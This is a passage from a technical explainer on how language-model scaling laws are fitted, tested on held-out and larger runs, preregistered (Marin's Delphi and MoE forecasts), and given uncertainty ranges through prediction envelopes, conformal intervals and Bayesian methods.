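They did not rank the effects numerically, but their descriptions suggest that the learning rate changed the recommended ratio most, followed by the range of model sizes, and that how compute was counted changed it least.

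In one study, the best learning rate for a 12-million-parameter model was four times the best rate for a 1-billion-parameter model. When the researchers fixed the rate at the value that suited the largest model, the small models trained at a quarter of their best rate. Yet this series of runs gave the lowest fitting error of all, so a researcher who chose between series by how well the curve fitted would have picked it.

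Li and colleagues tentatively recommend fixing the learning rate, or setting it by a formula, because searching for the best rate gave less stable fits. Lourie and colleagues advise the opposite. Both can be right about their own experiments. Li and colleagues tried only a few learning rates per run, and they suspect that each run missed its true optimum by a different amount, which added noise. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when they tried only 4 or 16 settings, but not when they tried hundreds. A fixed rate makes the errors more regular, but the example at the start of this section shows that regular errors can be worse for a forecast than noisy ones.

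The estimated effect of model size depended on very few runs. Only 8 of the 74 combinations of size and training length that Li and colleagues list used models with more than 100 million parameters, and removing those 8 shifted the recommended ratio substantially.

The range of tokens-per-parameter ratios affects the answer more directly. A ladder whose runs all have 18 or fewer tokens per parameter provides no evidence about higher ratios. The fitted optimum at large scale came out inside the range the researchers had chosen. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* reports a similar failure for forecasts of the loss. Laws fitted only to runs at compute-optimal ratios predicted runs at other ratios badly, with a typical error of 0.242 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.366 for the Kaplan formula. The uncertainty calculated from the fits was only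 about 0.05 for both, so most of the error was bias, although some of the Kaplan fits also failed because the optimiser left two constants at their starting values.

### Repeated data

Sometimes all the smaller runs are sound, but the large model will train under conditions that none of them covered. This commonly happens when a developer runs out of text and trains on the same text several times. Repetition may also have affected published exponents. DeepSeek found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.578 on OpenWebText2, a dataset of about 30 billion tokens, and attributed the exponent to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset with almost no repetition, and suspect that DeepSeek's runs had repeated the data.

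The Chinchilla formula has only one variable for data, D. If D counts every token processed, the formula treats the fortieth pass over a text as new text, but if D counts only unique tokens, the formula predicts no benefit from a second pass.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

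*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that repeating training data helps, with diminishing returns. It models this with a constant, R*, that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much new text, forty passes are equivalent to about 15 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same approach to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. The value of a repeated token can depend on the kind of model, so an R* fitted to one ladder of training runs may not apply to another.

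The formula still can't describe a network that overfits its training data. The predicted loss always falls as D′ grows, and D′ never shrinks. Muennighoff and colleagues gave model size a similar diminishing return, so in the formula a network too large for its data stops improving but never gets worse. According to Li and colleagues, Muennighoff's team also removed runs that performed badly because of too many parameters or too many passes. Their law therefore can't predict when a larger model or a longer run starts to make performance worse.

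Bryant and Liu trained networks in that regime. On 60,000 handwritten digits, validation loss was lowest at about 250,000 parameters, and larger networks did worse however long they trained. The Chinchilla formula cannot reproduce this, because the loss it predicts falls with every increase in model size. When Bryant and Liu fitted it to their four sets of experiments with repeated data, its typical error on the held-out high-compute runs was between about 17 and 39 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent on the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. Bryant and Liu's own law, described in the previous section, adds a term for overfitting.

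### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only one or a few of them. The total number of parameters can grow while the compute per token stays about the same, so a law with a single variable for model size can't describe such a model.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted a law to such models with up to hundreds of experts and hundreds of billions of parameters. Writing K for the number of experts and N for the size of the corresponding dense model, which has no routing, the law is

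log L = a log N + b log K + c log N log K + d

The effect of adding experts on log L is b + c log N. The fitted b is negative and the fitted c is positive, so adding experts helps less as the model grows. It stops helping when log N reaches −b/c, and beyond that size the law predicts that adding experts increases the loss.

This prediction depends on what the ladder held fixed. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws for these models, and only the one from Clark and colleagues has no term for training tokens. That law can describe only models trained on about as much text as the ones in its ladder. A larger model trained on the same amount of text has fewer tokens per parameter and can make less use of extra capacity. Under the law, that loss of benefit would appear to come from the experts.

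*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) includes training tokens and a further variable, granularity (G), which measures how many times smaller each expert is than the standard size:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of active parameters, those that a token passes through, and c is the floor. (The letters a, b and c are not the constants of the previous law, and γ is not the effective number of hyperparameters.) At any fixed G, this is the Chinchilla law with a different A. Finer experts reduce A by the same proportion at every scale, which is equivalent to multiplying the number of active parameters by a constant. So finer experts help at every size, and the paper concludes that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with model size and training budget, the opposite of what the 2022 law implies.

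The newer law has its own untested region. Its constant a rests on the assumption that a model with extremely fine experts can't beat a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Without a, the formula would predict that a small model with infinitely fine experts does as well as an infinitely large one. The formula also leaves out the compute used for routing, which grows with the number of experts. When the researchers included it in one comparison, G = 8 gave the best performance, and at G = 16 the extra routing compute outweighed the gain.

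## How is a fitted law tested before it is trusted at larger scale?

Researchers test a scaling law by fitting it to some of their training runs and checking its predictions on the rest. The choice of held-out runs determines which failures the test can detect. A law that accurately predicts held-out runs of intermediate size may still fail at ten times the compute of the largest run.

### Extrapolation loss

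Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, proposed judging a law by its extrapolation loss, its error on runs beyond the range of the fit. They write that earlier researchers had generally reported the constants that fitted best, often without checking how well those constants extrapolated.

One study tested several laws on learning curves, which show how one network's error changes as the amount of training data grows. It fitted each law to the lower half of each curve's range of data sizes and measured the prediction error on the upper half. The prediction error is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed values, so 0.01 means a typical miss of about 1 per cent. The study covered about 90 tasks in image recognition, translation and language modelling.

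Their main example is a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model, trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images. They gave it ten labelled examples of each class in ImageNet, a standard image set, and measured its error rate on new images. They modelled that error as a constant floor plus an amplitude times a power of the number of training images, counting repeats. They tried five exponents from −0.24 to −0.40, fitting the floor and amplitude for each on data up to 500 million images. The five curves nearly coincided over that range, and −0.24 fitted best. Between 1 and 2 billion images, however, −0.40 gave the most accurate forecast.

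Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 18 times as many images if the exponent is −0.24, but fewer than six times as many if it is −0.40.

Once the held-out images have been used to choose −0.40, they no longer provide an independent test of it. An independent test would require even larger runs that were not used to choose the constants.

### Choosing which runs to hide

In random cross-validation, a researcher splits the ladder at random into, say, five parts and predicts each part from a law fitted to the other four. This catches a law that follows the noise in individual runs. But a hidden run usually has neighbours on every side, so the test mostly measures interpolation. Hiding one whole compute budget at a time, as *Meta Models* did with the Delphi runs, is a somewhat harder test, but it still stays inside the ladder. Random splits are weaker still when the ladder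 includes repeated runs or several checkpoints from one run, because near-copies of a hidden point stay in the fit.

Holding out the largest runs is closer to how a law is used in practice. The researcher sorts the runs by compute, fits only those below a threshold and predicts the others. The main weakness is that these tests usually extrapolate less far than developers need. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested forecasts at no more than four times the largest scale they fitted in their main example, while developers often want to go a hundred times beyond their largest run. A law with the wrong shape can pass the test and still fail badly at that scale. The test also cannot detect a fault in the training recipe that changes the slope across all the runs.

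Training runs that vary both model size and the number of training tokens form a grid, and a researcher can leave one corner of it out of the fit. Predicting the corner with the largest models and the most tokens tests whether the formula combines the two effects correctly. Videau and colleagues did something close to this when they fitted only the low-compute edges of their grids, which exposed the weakness of the Chinchilla law's additive form. Runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters would not have revealed that weakness. A law that is accurate for large models trained on plenty of data may still be wrong about small models trained for a very long time.

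### Moving the cutoff

A single threshold gives a single verdict, so a more informative test repeats the exercise at several:

1. Fit the law to the smallest models only.
2. Record the constants and the error on all the larger models.
3. Add the next size to the fit and repeat.

If the formula is right and the runs are good, the fitted constants should stabilize as the cutoff rises. If they keep drifting in one direction, the formula probably has the wrong shape, or the training recipe suits some sizes better than others.

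*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) applies this test to an extension of the Chinchilla law. The extended law covers networks trained on repeated or paraphrased text as well as fresh text, and it counts each repeated or paraphrased token as a fraction of a fresh one. The models had 14 million to 600 million parameters. The table gives the results, with errors measured as root-mean-square differences in log loss.

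| Largest model in the fit | Runs in the fit | Runs held out | Data exponent β | In-sample error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 103 | 204 | 0.34 | 0.048 | 0.079 |
| 60 million | 173 | 134 | 0.35 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 100 million | 180 | 127 | 0.35 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 190 million | 235 | 72 | 0.49 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

From the second row down, the held-out error stays near 0.05 while β rises from 0.35 to 0.49. Halving the data term takes about seven times as many tokens when β is 0.35, and about four times as many when it is 0.49. The forecasts hardly changed, so the other constants must have changed to compensate, as they can along a flat direction of the fit. A stable forecast therefore doesn't imply a stable constant. Qin and colleagues write that from 60 million parameters on, β is within 0.03 of its value in the fit to all the runs, but that value is about 0.435,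 and the β values in their table differ from it by 0.05 to 0.09.

The steady error is also weaker evidence than it looks. The test gets easier down the table, because the largest held-out model is 20 times the size of the largest fitted one in the first row but only about three times in the last. The second and third rows are nearly the same fit, since the 100-million-parameter models added only seven runs. An error of 0.05 is about 5 per cent of the loss, so a law could get the trend quite wrong without noticeably increasing the error.

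*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about runs from Marin's Delphi ladder, lets readers change the compute cutoff for runs used in the fit. The page holds out runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. Lowering the cutoff to 2 × 10^20 removes the largest of the small runs from the fit and makes the forecasts worse. Lowering it further makes the fit collapse. This is consistent with the weights in the analysis by Lourie and colleagues, where the runs at the ends of a ladder have the most influence on a distant forecast.

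Some drift in the fitted constants is normal at low cutoffs, even if the formula is exactly right, because a fit to a few runs over a short range has large standard errors. The drift is evidence against a law only when it is larger than those errors. Even if the constants settle, the test can't detect a change in the trend that begins above the largest run.

### Patterns in the errors

If a law's formula has the right shape, its residuals (the relative errors on the individual runs) should scatter randomly around zero. Researchers can check this by plotting the residuals against model size, tokens, compute and tokens per parameter, and looking for long stretches with the same sign.

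Fitting a power law without a floor to runs that have one leaves a typical pattern in the residuals. On logarithmic axes the true curve bends and the fitted line doesn't, so the line is too high in the middle of the range of scales and too low at both ends. Each residual may be smaller than the noise, but the order of their signs reveals the misfit, provided there are enough runs. If the signs were random, nine residuals would change sign no more than twice about one time in seven. With 30 residuals, that would happen less than once in a million.

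The runs that researchers discard can also have something in common. Qin and colleagues dropped the 15 worst-fitting of their 356 runs, one at a time, refitting after each. All 15 came from the two smallest model sizes, 14 million and 30 million parameters. They describe these as noisy small-scale points, which is plausible, since small models are harder to tune. But outliers that all come from one end of the size range may also mean that the formula doesn't hold there.

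The number of runs dropped had a large effect on the exponent. With no runs dropped, β was 0.298, with 15 dropped it was 0.437, and with 30 dropped it was 0.482. The first and last values both lie outside the 95 per cent interval of 0.40 to 0.47 that Qin and colleagues report. Unlike the Chinchilla error, this variation did not come from the optimiser, which reached the same constants to four significant figures from more than 30 starting points. The in-sample error on fresh-text runs fell from 0.076 to 0.030 as more runs were dropped, but dropping the worst-fitting runs would lower it under any law.

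Residual checks can't distinguish between two laws whose predictions differ by less than the noise at every scale tested. They also can't detect a flaw in the training recipe if the results still follow a clean power law.

### Comparing with a simpler forecast

Whether a prediction error of 2 per cent is good depends on how well a simpler method would have done. The simplest methods to compare against are assuming that the loss will stop improving, extending a straight line through the last few runs on logarithmic axes, and fitting a plain power law.

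Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared the plain power law with a version that adds a floor. On five language models of 17 million to 1.07 billion parameters, the plain law's extrapolation error was between 1.5 and 2.3 per cent, and adding a floor cut it to between 0.06 and 0.19 per cent. On five translation tasks, the plain law missed by 17 to 26 per cent and the law with a floor by 1 to 6 per cent. But on ten tests of language skills from BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmark tasks, the floor made no overall difference. The researchers suggest that these curves were too noisy.

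A comparison between fitted laws is more informative the further it extends beyond the data used to fit them. Nearly every smooth curve predicts well over a short range, so a simple law and an elaborate one that do equally well there may still disagree at 100 times the compute.

### Which runs to put in the fit

Choshen and colleagues, in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, used held-out tests to determine which runs to include in a fit. They collected losses from 485 published language models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Forecasts were substantially more accurate when the fits included losses from partway through training as well as final losses. All else being equal, the best forecasts came from models close in size to the target. But repeated runs vary so much that training several small models was sometimes more useful than training one larger model.

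They also found that model families are often similar enough to share constants. A developer can sometimes train a single model from a new family and forecast the rest by borrowing the other constants from families with the same architecture. This saves compute, but it assumes that the new recipe scales as the old ones did, which is often what the developer wants to find out.

Fitting to intermediate losses also requires care, because they aren't comparable with final losses when the learning rate decays over each run, and Li and colleagues got unreliable results from adding them. Checkpoints from one run also share the same random start and settings, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred separate runs.

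### A particle-physics forecast at 113 times the compute

Some laws have passed demanding tests of this kind. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (*Predict before you train*, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. They used 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, each with at most 3 × 10^18 FLOP. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. They then trained five larger models and compared the results with the law's predictions.

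| Parameters | Compute, in multiples of the largest fitted budget | Measured loss | Predicted loss | Error of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7859 | 0.7807 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7706 | 0.7732 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7675 | 0.7678 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7634 | 0.7633 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 | −0.22% |

The average error was 0.26 per cent, far lower than that of a forecast of no further improvement. At the top of the fitted range, with a billion jets (the most in any fitted run), the law gives a loss of about 0.84, 6 to 10 per cent above the five measured values.

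The five losses differ from one another by only about 3.5 per cent, however, and the law was less accurate about those differences than about their general level. Between 16 million and 35 million parameters, the loss fell by 0.0153, twice the predicted 0.0075. From there to 397 million it fell by 0.0123, when the law had predicted 0.0165. The errors in the last four rows drift steadily from +0.34 to −0.22 per cent, which suggests that the law overestimates the benefit of making these models larger. If the drift continues, forecasts for still larger models will be too optimistic. (Four runs are too few to be sure.)

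The distance is also shorter than the figure of 113 suggests, at least in the amount of training data. All five models trained on 3 billion jets, only three times the most in any fitted run, and under the law the data term makes up well over 90 per cent of their loss. The models made about 2.8 passes over the same billion jets, and Uslu and colleagues measured the loss on those training jets, so any memorising of repeated jets would have lowered the measured loss.

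Several constants remained uncertain despite the good forecasts. Different fitting methods put the floor anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 and fit almost equally well. The law put the best model size for the full billion jets at or below 100,000 parameters, smaller than any model in the ladder. The five large models were all far larger, so they did not test this estimate, which Uslu and colleagues treat as an order of magnitude at most.

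### Delphi and its training recipe

Marin extrapolated further still. Its forecast for the largest Delphi run, at 300 times the fitted compute, came within 0.2 per cent of the actual result (Will Held and the Marin community, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, 2026).

Near 10^23 FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla law implies that an error of 0.2 per cent in the loss corresponds to a change of about 11 per cent in compute, and an error of 1 per cent to a factor of about 1.7. These figures are only a guide, because Delphi has a different data mixture. The largest run was also one of the forecast's better results. Marin held out runs at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, with several random starts. The forecast's average miss over the seven larger runs in *Meta Models* was 0.018 nats, which is 0.6 to 0.9 per cent of a loss between 2 and 3 nats.

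Much of Marin's effort went into the training recipe, which fixes how every setting changes with scale. The aim of such a recipe is to train each model about equally well for its size, so that poor tuning at one end doesn't tilt the trend. It has four main parts:

- A fixed rule turns a compute budget into a model configuration, so nobody chooses the shape of a large model by hand.
- A transfer rule sets the learning rate as the network grows, and a correction of (T₀/T)^0.3 lowers it for longer runs. T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion.
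- An optimiser called AdamH keeps each of the network's main weight matrices at its original overall size. This removes the need for weight decay, a setting that would otherwise need tuning at each scale.
- The warm-up takes the first 10 per cent of every run and the final decay takes the last 20 per cent.

The correction for run length multiplies the learning rate by 0.74 for a run of 7 billion tokens and by 0.19 for the largest run, of 628 billion. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* that researchers had studied how to carry settings from small models to large ones, but not from short runs to long ones.

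The batch size also grows with the run. The two model cards, Marin's public descriptions of its models, show that a model trained on 7 billion tokens took about 53,000 updates, while the largest, according to Marin's *About Delphi*, took about 75,000 on 90 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size and warm-up at every scale, so their small models got few updates and spent much of their training warming up.

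A good recipe was not enough by itself. When *Meta Models* fitted the Chinchilla law to the same ladder, the law missed the larger runs by about eight times as much as Marin's forecast. Marin also had an easier task than a general law does. Its held-out runs were the ones its recipe gave as best for each budget, so it only had to forecast the loss along a single line through the grid.

Marin also used the ladder to forecast benchmark scores. A scaling law first predicts a smooth measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer. An S-shaped curve, fitted to other developers' models, then converts that measure into accuracy. Below about 10^21 FLOP, Delphi's accuracy stays near chance on the harder tests, so the steep part of the curve has to be estimated from the other models rather than from Delphi's small runs. The method works only if the relationship between the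 smooth measure and accuracy is the same for Delphi as for those models.

### Why register a forecast in advance?

Marin published its Delphi forecast before the run finished, and did the same for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports a registered loss of 2.252 and a final loss below it. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the result within 1 per cent of the prediction, so the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25. A loss below the forecast is better for the model, but it is still an error in the law.

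A forecast is stronger evidence than a fit made after the result is known, because the forecaster can't adjust the analysis to match it. Someone who already knows the final loss can choose among formulas, cutoffs, outlier rules and ways of weighting the runs, and each choice may be defensible. Qin and colleagues, for example, tried seven levels of trimming and got seven different exponents.

Suppose that forecast errors at some distance have a standard deviation of 1 per cent. One forecast then has about a 16 per cent chance of landing within 0.2 per cent of the truth. If a researcher tries ten versions of the analysis, all with independent errors, and reports the best one, the chance is about 82 per cent. Real versions share most of their data, so their errors are correlated and the advantage is smaller. A researcher can gain this advantage without intending to mislead anyone.

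When a forecast is published matters as well as when it is made. OpenAI made its GPT-4 forecast shortly after training began but published it along with the result, so readers have to rely on the company's account of the order. Uslu and colleagues likewise say that they trained the five large models after fitting the law. Marin's forecasts were public before the outcome was known, so readers would have seen a failure too. When forecasts are published only with their results, readers may hear only about the ones that worked.

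Registration doesn't remove luck, and one run is still only one test. Nor does it prove that the constants are right.

Few published laws have had a test of this kind. Uslu and colleagues write that physicists had fitted earlier scaling laws for jets only in retrospect, to all the available runs. The (Mis)Fitting survey found that 45 of its 51 papers summarised their trends with a power law. It also found that most left out details needed to reproduce the results, so outsiders can't easily repeat the fits with a different cutoff.

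Marin has since registered a forecast for a much larger model, with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) and 18 trillion training tokens. The plans and predicted loss are on GitHub. The team also predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a model predicts text (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall reported that it was in line with the predictions. The run finished on 5 November (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026).

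That run is a harder test than Delphi for two reasons. Its learning rate came from a fitted formula, in which the rate is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.35 and the network's width to the power −0.34, so the forecast of the loss depends on a second extrapolation. The team also changed the data mixture during training and lengthened the passages that the model reads from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. Both changes can shift the training loss even if the model is no better or worse, so a score on a fixed benchmark such as Paloma is a fairer target for the forecast.

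## How much uncertainty should a forecast carry?

A forecast from a scaling law is usually a single number, calculated from the constants that give the lowest fitting error. Someone who sees only that number can't tell how tightly the training runs constrain it.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose considering all near-optimal fits, meaning every set of constants whose fitting error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible error. The range of these fits' forecasts at a given scale is the prediction envelope. When many good models disagree, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, a term Leo Breiman introduced to statistics in 2001. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

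### An ambiguous ladder

Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten artificial runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP. The true loss followed a power law whose exponent changed from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP, and each run had a random error of about 2 per cent. They chose this shape to make the runs ambiguous, then fitted L = E + A/C^α to them.

Two fits had errors that differed by less than 0.12 per cent, and both errors were within 1 per cent of the best possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 74.6-fold. At that scale, 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the envelope of predicted losses ran from 0.120 to 0.239.

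The formula that generated the runs gives a true loss of 0.045 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the lowest forecast in the envelope. The bend in the true curve looks like the start of a floor, so the near-optimal fits all include a floor that doesn't exist. An envelope can't show that the formula is wrong, because it shows only how much the constants of one formula can vary. A check of the residuals should have revealed the problem, since even the best fit misses by about 6 per cent on average, nearly four times what the random errors alone would cause.

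### Finding the envelope

The usual search from a grid of starting points returns one fit and can't find all the others that are nearly as good. Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound, which divides the possible values of the constants into regions and rules out whole regions at once.

They first rewrite the law so that every constant pushes the predictions in the same direction. For a law with one variable x, whose smallest run is at x_min, the new form is

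L = E + P × r^s, with s = ln(x/x_min), P = A/x_min^α and r = e^(−α)

P is the size of the power-law term at the smallest run, and r is the factor that multiplies this term each time x grows by a factor of about 2.72. This form gives the same curves as before. Since s is never negative on the ladder, raising E, P or r never lowers a predicted loss. Given a separate range for each constant, the three lowest values therefore give the lowest prediction for every run, and the three highest values give the highest. The Chinchilla law works the same way, with two power-law terms and five constants.

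Suppose a ladder has runs at x = 1 and x = 100, with losses of 4.000 and 2.760. Take the box with E from 1.5 to 1.6, P from 2.1 to 2.2 and r from 0.80 to 0.82. Its corners give losses of 3.6 to 3.8 for the first run and 2.25 to 2.48 for the second. Every fit in the box therefore misses the first run by at least 5 per cent and the second by at least 10 per cent. If the search has already found a fit that misses by 1 per cent, it can discard the whole box.

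The search for the best fit goes like this:

1. Start with one box that covers all plausible constants.
2. Calculate the lowest error that any fit in the box could have, by giving each run the prediction in the box's range that is closest to its observed loss.
3. Take the box with the lowest such bound, cut it in half across its widest side, and try the corners of each half as candidate fits.
4. Discard any half whose bound is no better than the best fit found so far.
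5. Repeat from step 3 until the best fit found is within the chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

The bound in step 2 is optimistic because the best predictions for different runs may need different constants, but it tightens as the boxes shrink. When the search stops, no fit inside the starting box can beat the result by more than the tolerance.

A second search finds the top of the envelope. It ranks the boxes by the highest loss they can predict at the target scale, splits the top-ranked box, and discards any box that can't contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when every fit in the top-ranked box is near-optimal to within a small extra allowance. The highest prediction in that box is the top of the envelope. A mirror-image search finds the bottom. For the artificial ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei ran both searches at 49 scales, and each search took at most 45 seconds.

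The method gets slower as the law gains constants. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 8 for a three-constant law and by 32 for a five-constant one. Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the best five-constant fits on real ladders, but they did not have enough compute to calculate certified envelopes at tight tolerances. Variable projection would leave fewer constants to search, but it needs plain squared errors, and they used the standard Huber loss on log residuals. They say log residuals also give better extrapolation in their experience.

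### Four real ladders

They next examined four published ladders. The last column of the table gives the scale of their forecasts, 300 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

| Ladder | Runs in the fit | Largest run (FLOP) | Forecast scale (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 123 | 3 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^23 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 10^22 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 149 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
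| Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^23 |

For each ladder, Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the Chinchilla law by Approach 3 from 3,125 starting points, close to the original 4,500. They then searched for fits with the same or lower error that predicted the highest and lowest losses at the forecast scale, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between these two fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. The true ranges are at least this wide, because the local search, run from 20 starting points, could have missed more extreme fits.

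Branch and bound also showed that the standard fits had fitting errors between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. More starting points usually improved the fit, but on the Llama 3 ladder 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

The 14-fold and 146-fold figures therefore reflect both ambiguity in the data and an optimiser that stopped short, as Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge. If the standard fit had been the best possible, only an exact tie could have matched it, and the range would have shrunk to nothing however noisy the runs were. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber penalties over the runs and left the optimiser's settings at their defaults. Besiroglu and colleagues blamed the same combination for the faulty Chinchilla constants, so it may also have stopped these fits early.

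The tolerance should depend on the noise, to separate the two problems. If the formula is right and the runs' errors are independent, a standard likelihood test identifies the fits compatible with the data. For ladders of 81 to 149 runs, a 95 per cent interval for one forecast includes fits with errors up to roughly 1 to 5 per cent above the minimum, depending on the ladder's size and the distribution of the errors. An excess of 2 per cent is in that range, and 180 per cent is far outside it. With ten runs the tolerance would be 20 per cent or more, so the 1 per cent used for the artificial ladder was strict.

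Mlodozeniec and Frei also note that their envelopes treat the observed losses as fixed, so the envelopes don't show how much the best fit would move if someone retrained the ladder with different random seeds.

### How did the Delphi forecast succeed?

Delphi is one of the four ladders, and the table's forecast scale is almost exactly the compute of Delphi's largest run. Marin predicted that run's final loss to within 0.2 per cent, which needs explaining if the same small runs allow at least a 14-fold range in compute.

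Some of the conflict comes from the units. Near a given scale, a small change in loss ΔL corresponds to a change in the logarithm of compute of about

Δ ln C ≈ ΔL / (b × (L − E))

where b is the exponent of the law in compute. The reducible loss, L − E, shrinks as models grow, so the same error in loss corresponds to a larger factor in compute at larger scales. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, which are only a rough guide to Delphi, a 14-fold range of compute centred on 10^23 FLOP is a range of only about 5 per cent in loss, and a 146-fold range is about 10 per cent.

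An error of 0.2 per cent is still small compared with 5 per cent. But the edges of an envelope come from the most extreme fits the search found, and the envelope doesn't assign probabilities to the forecasts inside it. A forecast near the middle can be accurate even when the envelope is wide.

The envelope also describes a different law from the one Marin used. Marin forecast the loss only for the best model at each budget, while the envelope covers all five constants of the Chinchilla law. When the Chinchilla law was fitted to the same 81 runs, its predictions for the larger runs were much further off than Marin's, so a wide envelope was appropriate for that law.

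The recipe may have helped by reducing the scatter between runs. Take law 1 from the earlier one-variable example, L = 1.8 + 2.2x^−0.18, with 70 runs spread evenly along a ladder that ends at x = 100. If each run has a random error of 0.02 nats, the forecast at x = 30,000 has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, or 1.9 per cent, which is about how much the loss would change if compute doubled. The chance that the forecast is within 0.2 per cent of the true loss is about one in twelve. If a better recipe cuts the random error to 0.005 nats, the standard error falls to about 0.5 per cent and the chance rises to one in three.

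Prior knowledge can also narrow a forecast. A team that has seen many ladders knows roughly which exponents and floors to expect, and can reject a near-optimal fit whose floor is implausible. But this is unlikely to explain accuracy of 0.2 per cent. In the same example, if the curve has to pass through the losses at both ends of the ladder, changing the exponent by 0.01 moves the forecast at x = 30,000 by about 0.03 nats. A forecast within 0.2 per cent would therefore require knowing the exponent to about 0.0014, and the exponents in the original and refitted Chinchilla constants differ by far more than that.

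Luck probably played a part too, since Marin's average forecast error on the seven larger runs was three or four times its error on the largest. The success is good evidence for Marin's recipe and forecasting method, but it doesn't show that the 81 small runs determine the five constants of the Chinchilla law.

### Bootstrap and conformal intervals

Researchers usually express uncertainty as the spread of bootstrap refits. Bryant and Liu explain why this spread is too narrow for a forecast. It measures how much the fitted curve moves between refits, but a new run also has its own random error. The spread also shrinks as the ladder gains runs, even if the formula has the wrong shape and every refit is wrong in the same way.

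In an extreme case, they fitted the Chinchilla law to networks trained on repeated images of handwritten digits, and its typical error on the held-out high-compute runs was 39 per cent. The error barely changed across 200 bootstrap refits, with the middle 95 per cent of values between 38.8 and 39.7 per cent.

Bryant and Liu recommend conformal prediction instead, which bases the interval on the errors that the law made in earlier forecasts. To extrapolate in compute, their procedure is:

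1. Sort the runs by compute and fit the law to the lowest 40 per cent.
2. Predict all the runs above the cut and record the errors, as differences between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses.
3. Move the cut up by 5 per cent of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85 per cent.
4. Pool the errors and find the range that leaves out the highest 5 per cent and the lowest 5 per cent.
5. Fit the law to all the runs, make the new forecast, and adjust it by that range.

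Suppose the pooled errors range from 1 per cent too low to 3 per cent too high. A forecast loss of 2.00 then becomes an interval of about 1.94 to 2.02. The interval is lopsided because the law has tended to overestimate the loss, so this method can correct for some of the bias that the bootstrap ignores. On the seven distant Farseer runs, the Chinchilla law overestimated the loss and had a wide interval. The saturating and Farseer laws had narrow intervals and predicted losses close to the measured ones.

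Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which here means that the new forecast's error comes from the same distribution as the earlier errors. This is reasonable for a forecast slightly beyond the ladder but doubtful for a distant one. Delphi's 81 small runs cover a 111-fold range of compute, so even with the cut at 40 per cent, the procedure would test forecasts at no more than about 20 times the largest run in the fit. Errors at that distance are weak evidence about the error of a forecast at 300 times. Many of the pooled errors also come from the same runs, because the procedure predicts the largest runs again each time the cut moves.

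### Bayesian forecasts

A Bayesian forecast starts from a prior, a statement of which curves are plausible before any runs exist, and then gives more weight to the curves that match the runs. It produces a probability distribution for the loss at each larger scale. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, argue that point estimates are too risky for deciding whether to spend more compute. If the observed part of a curve is flat, for example, the loss may have levelled off for good or may not yet have begun its steep fall, and a single fit can predict only one of these outcomes.

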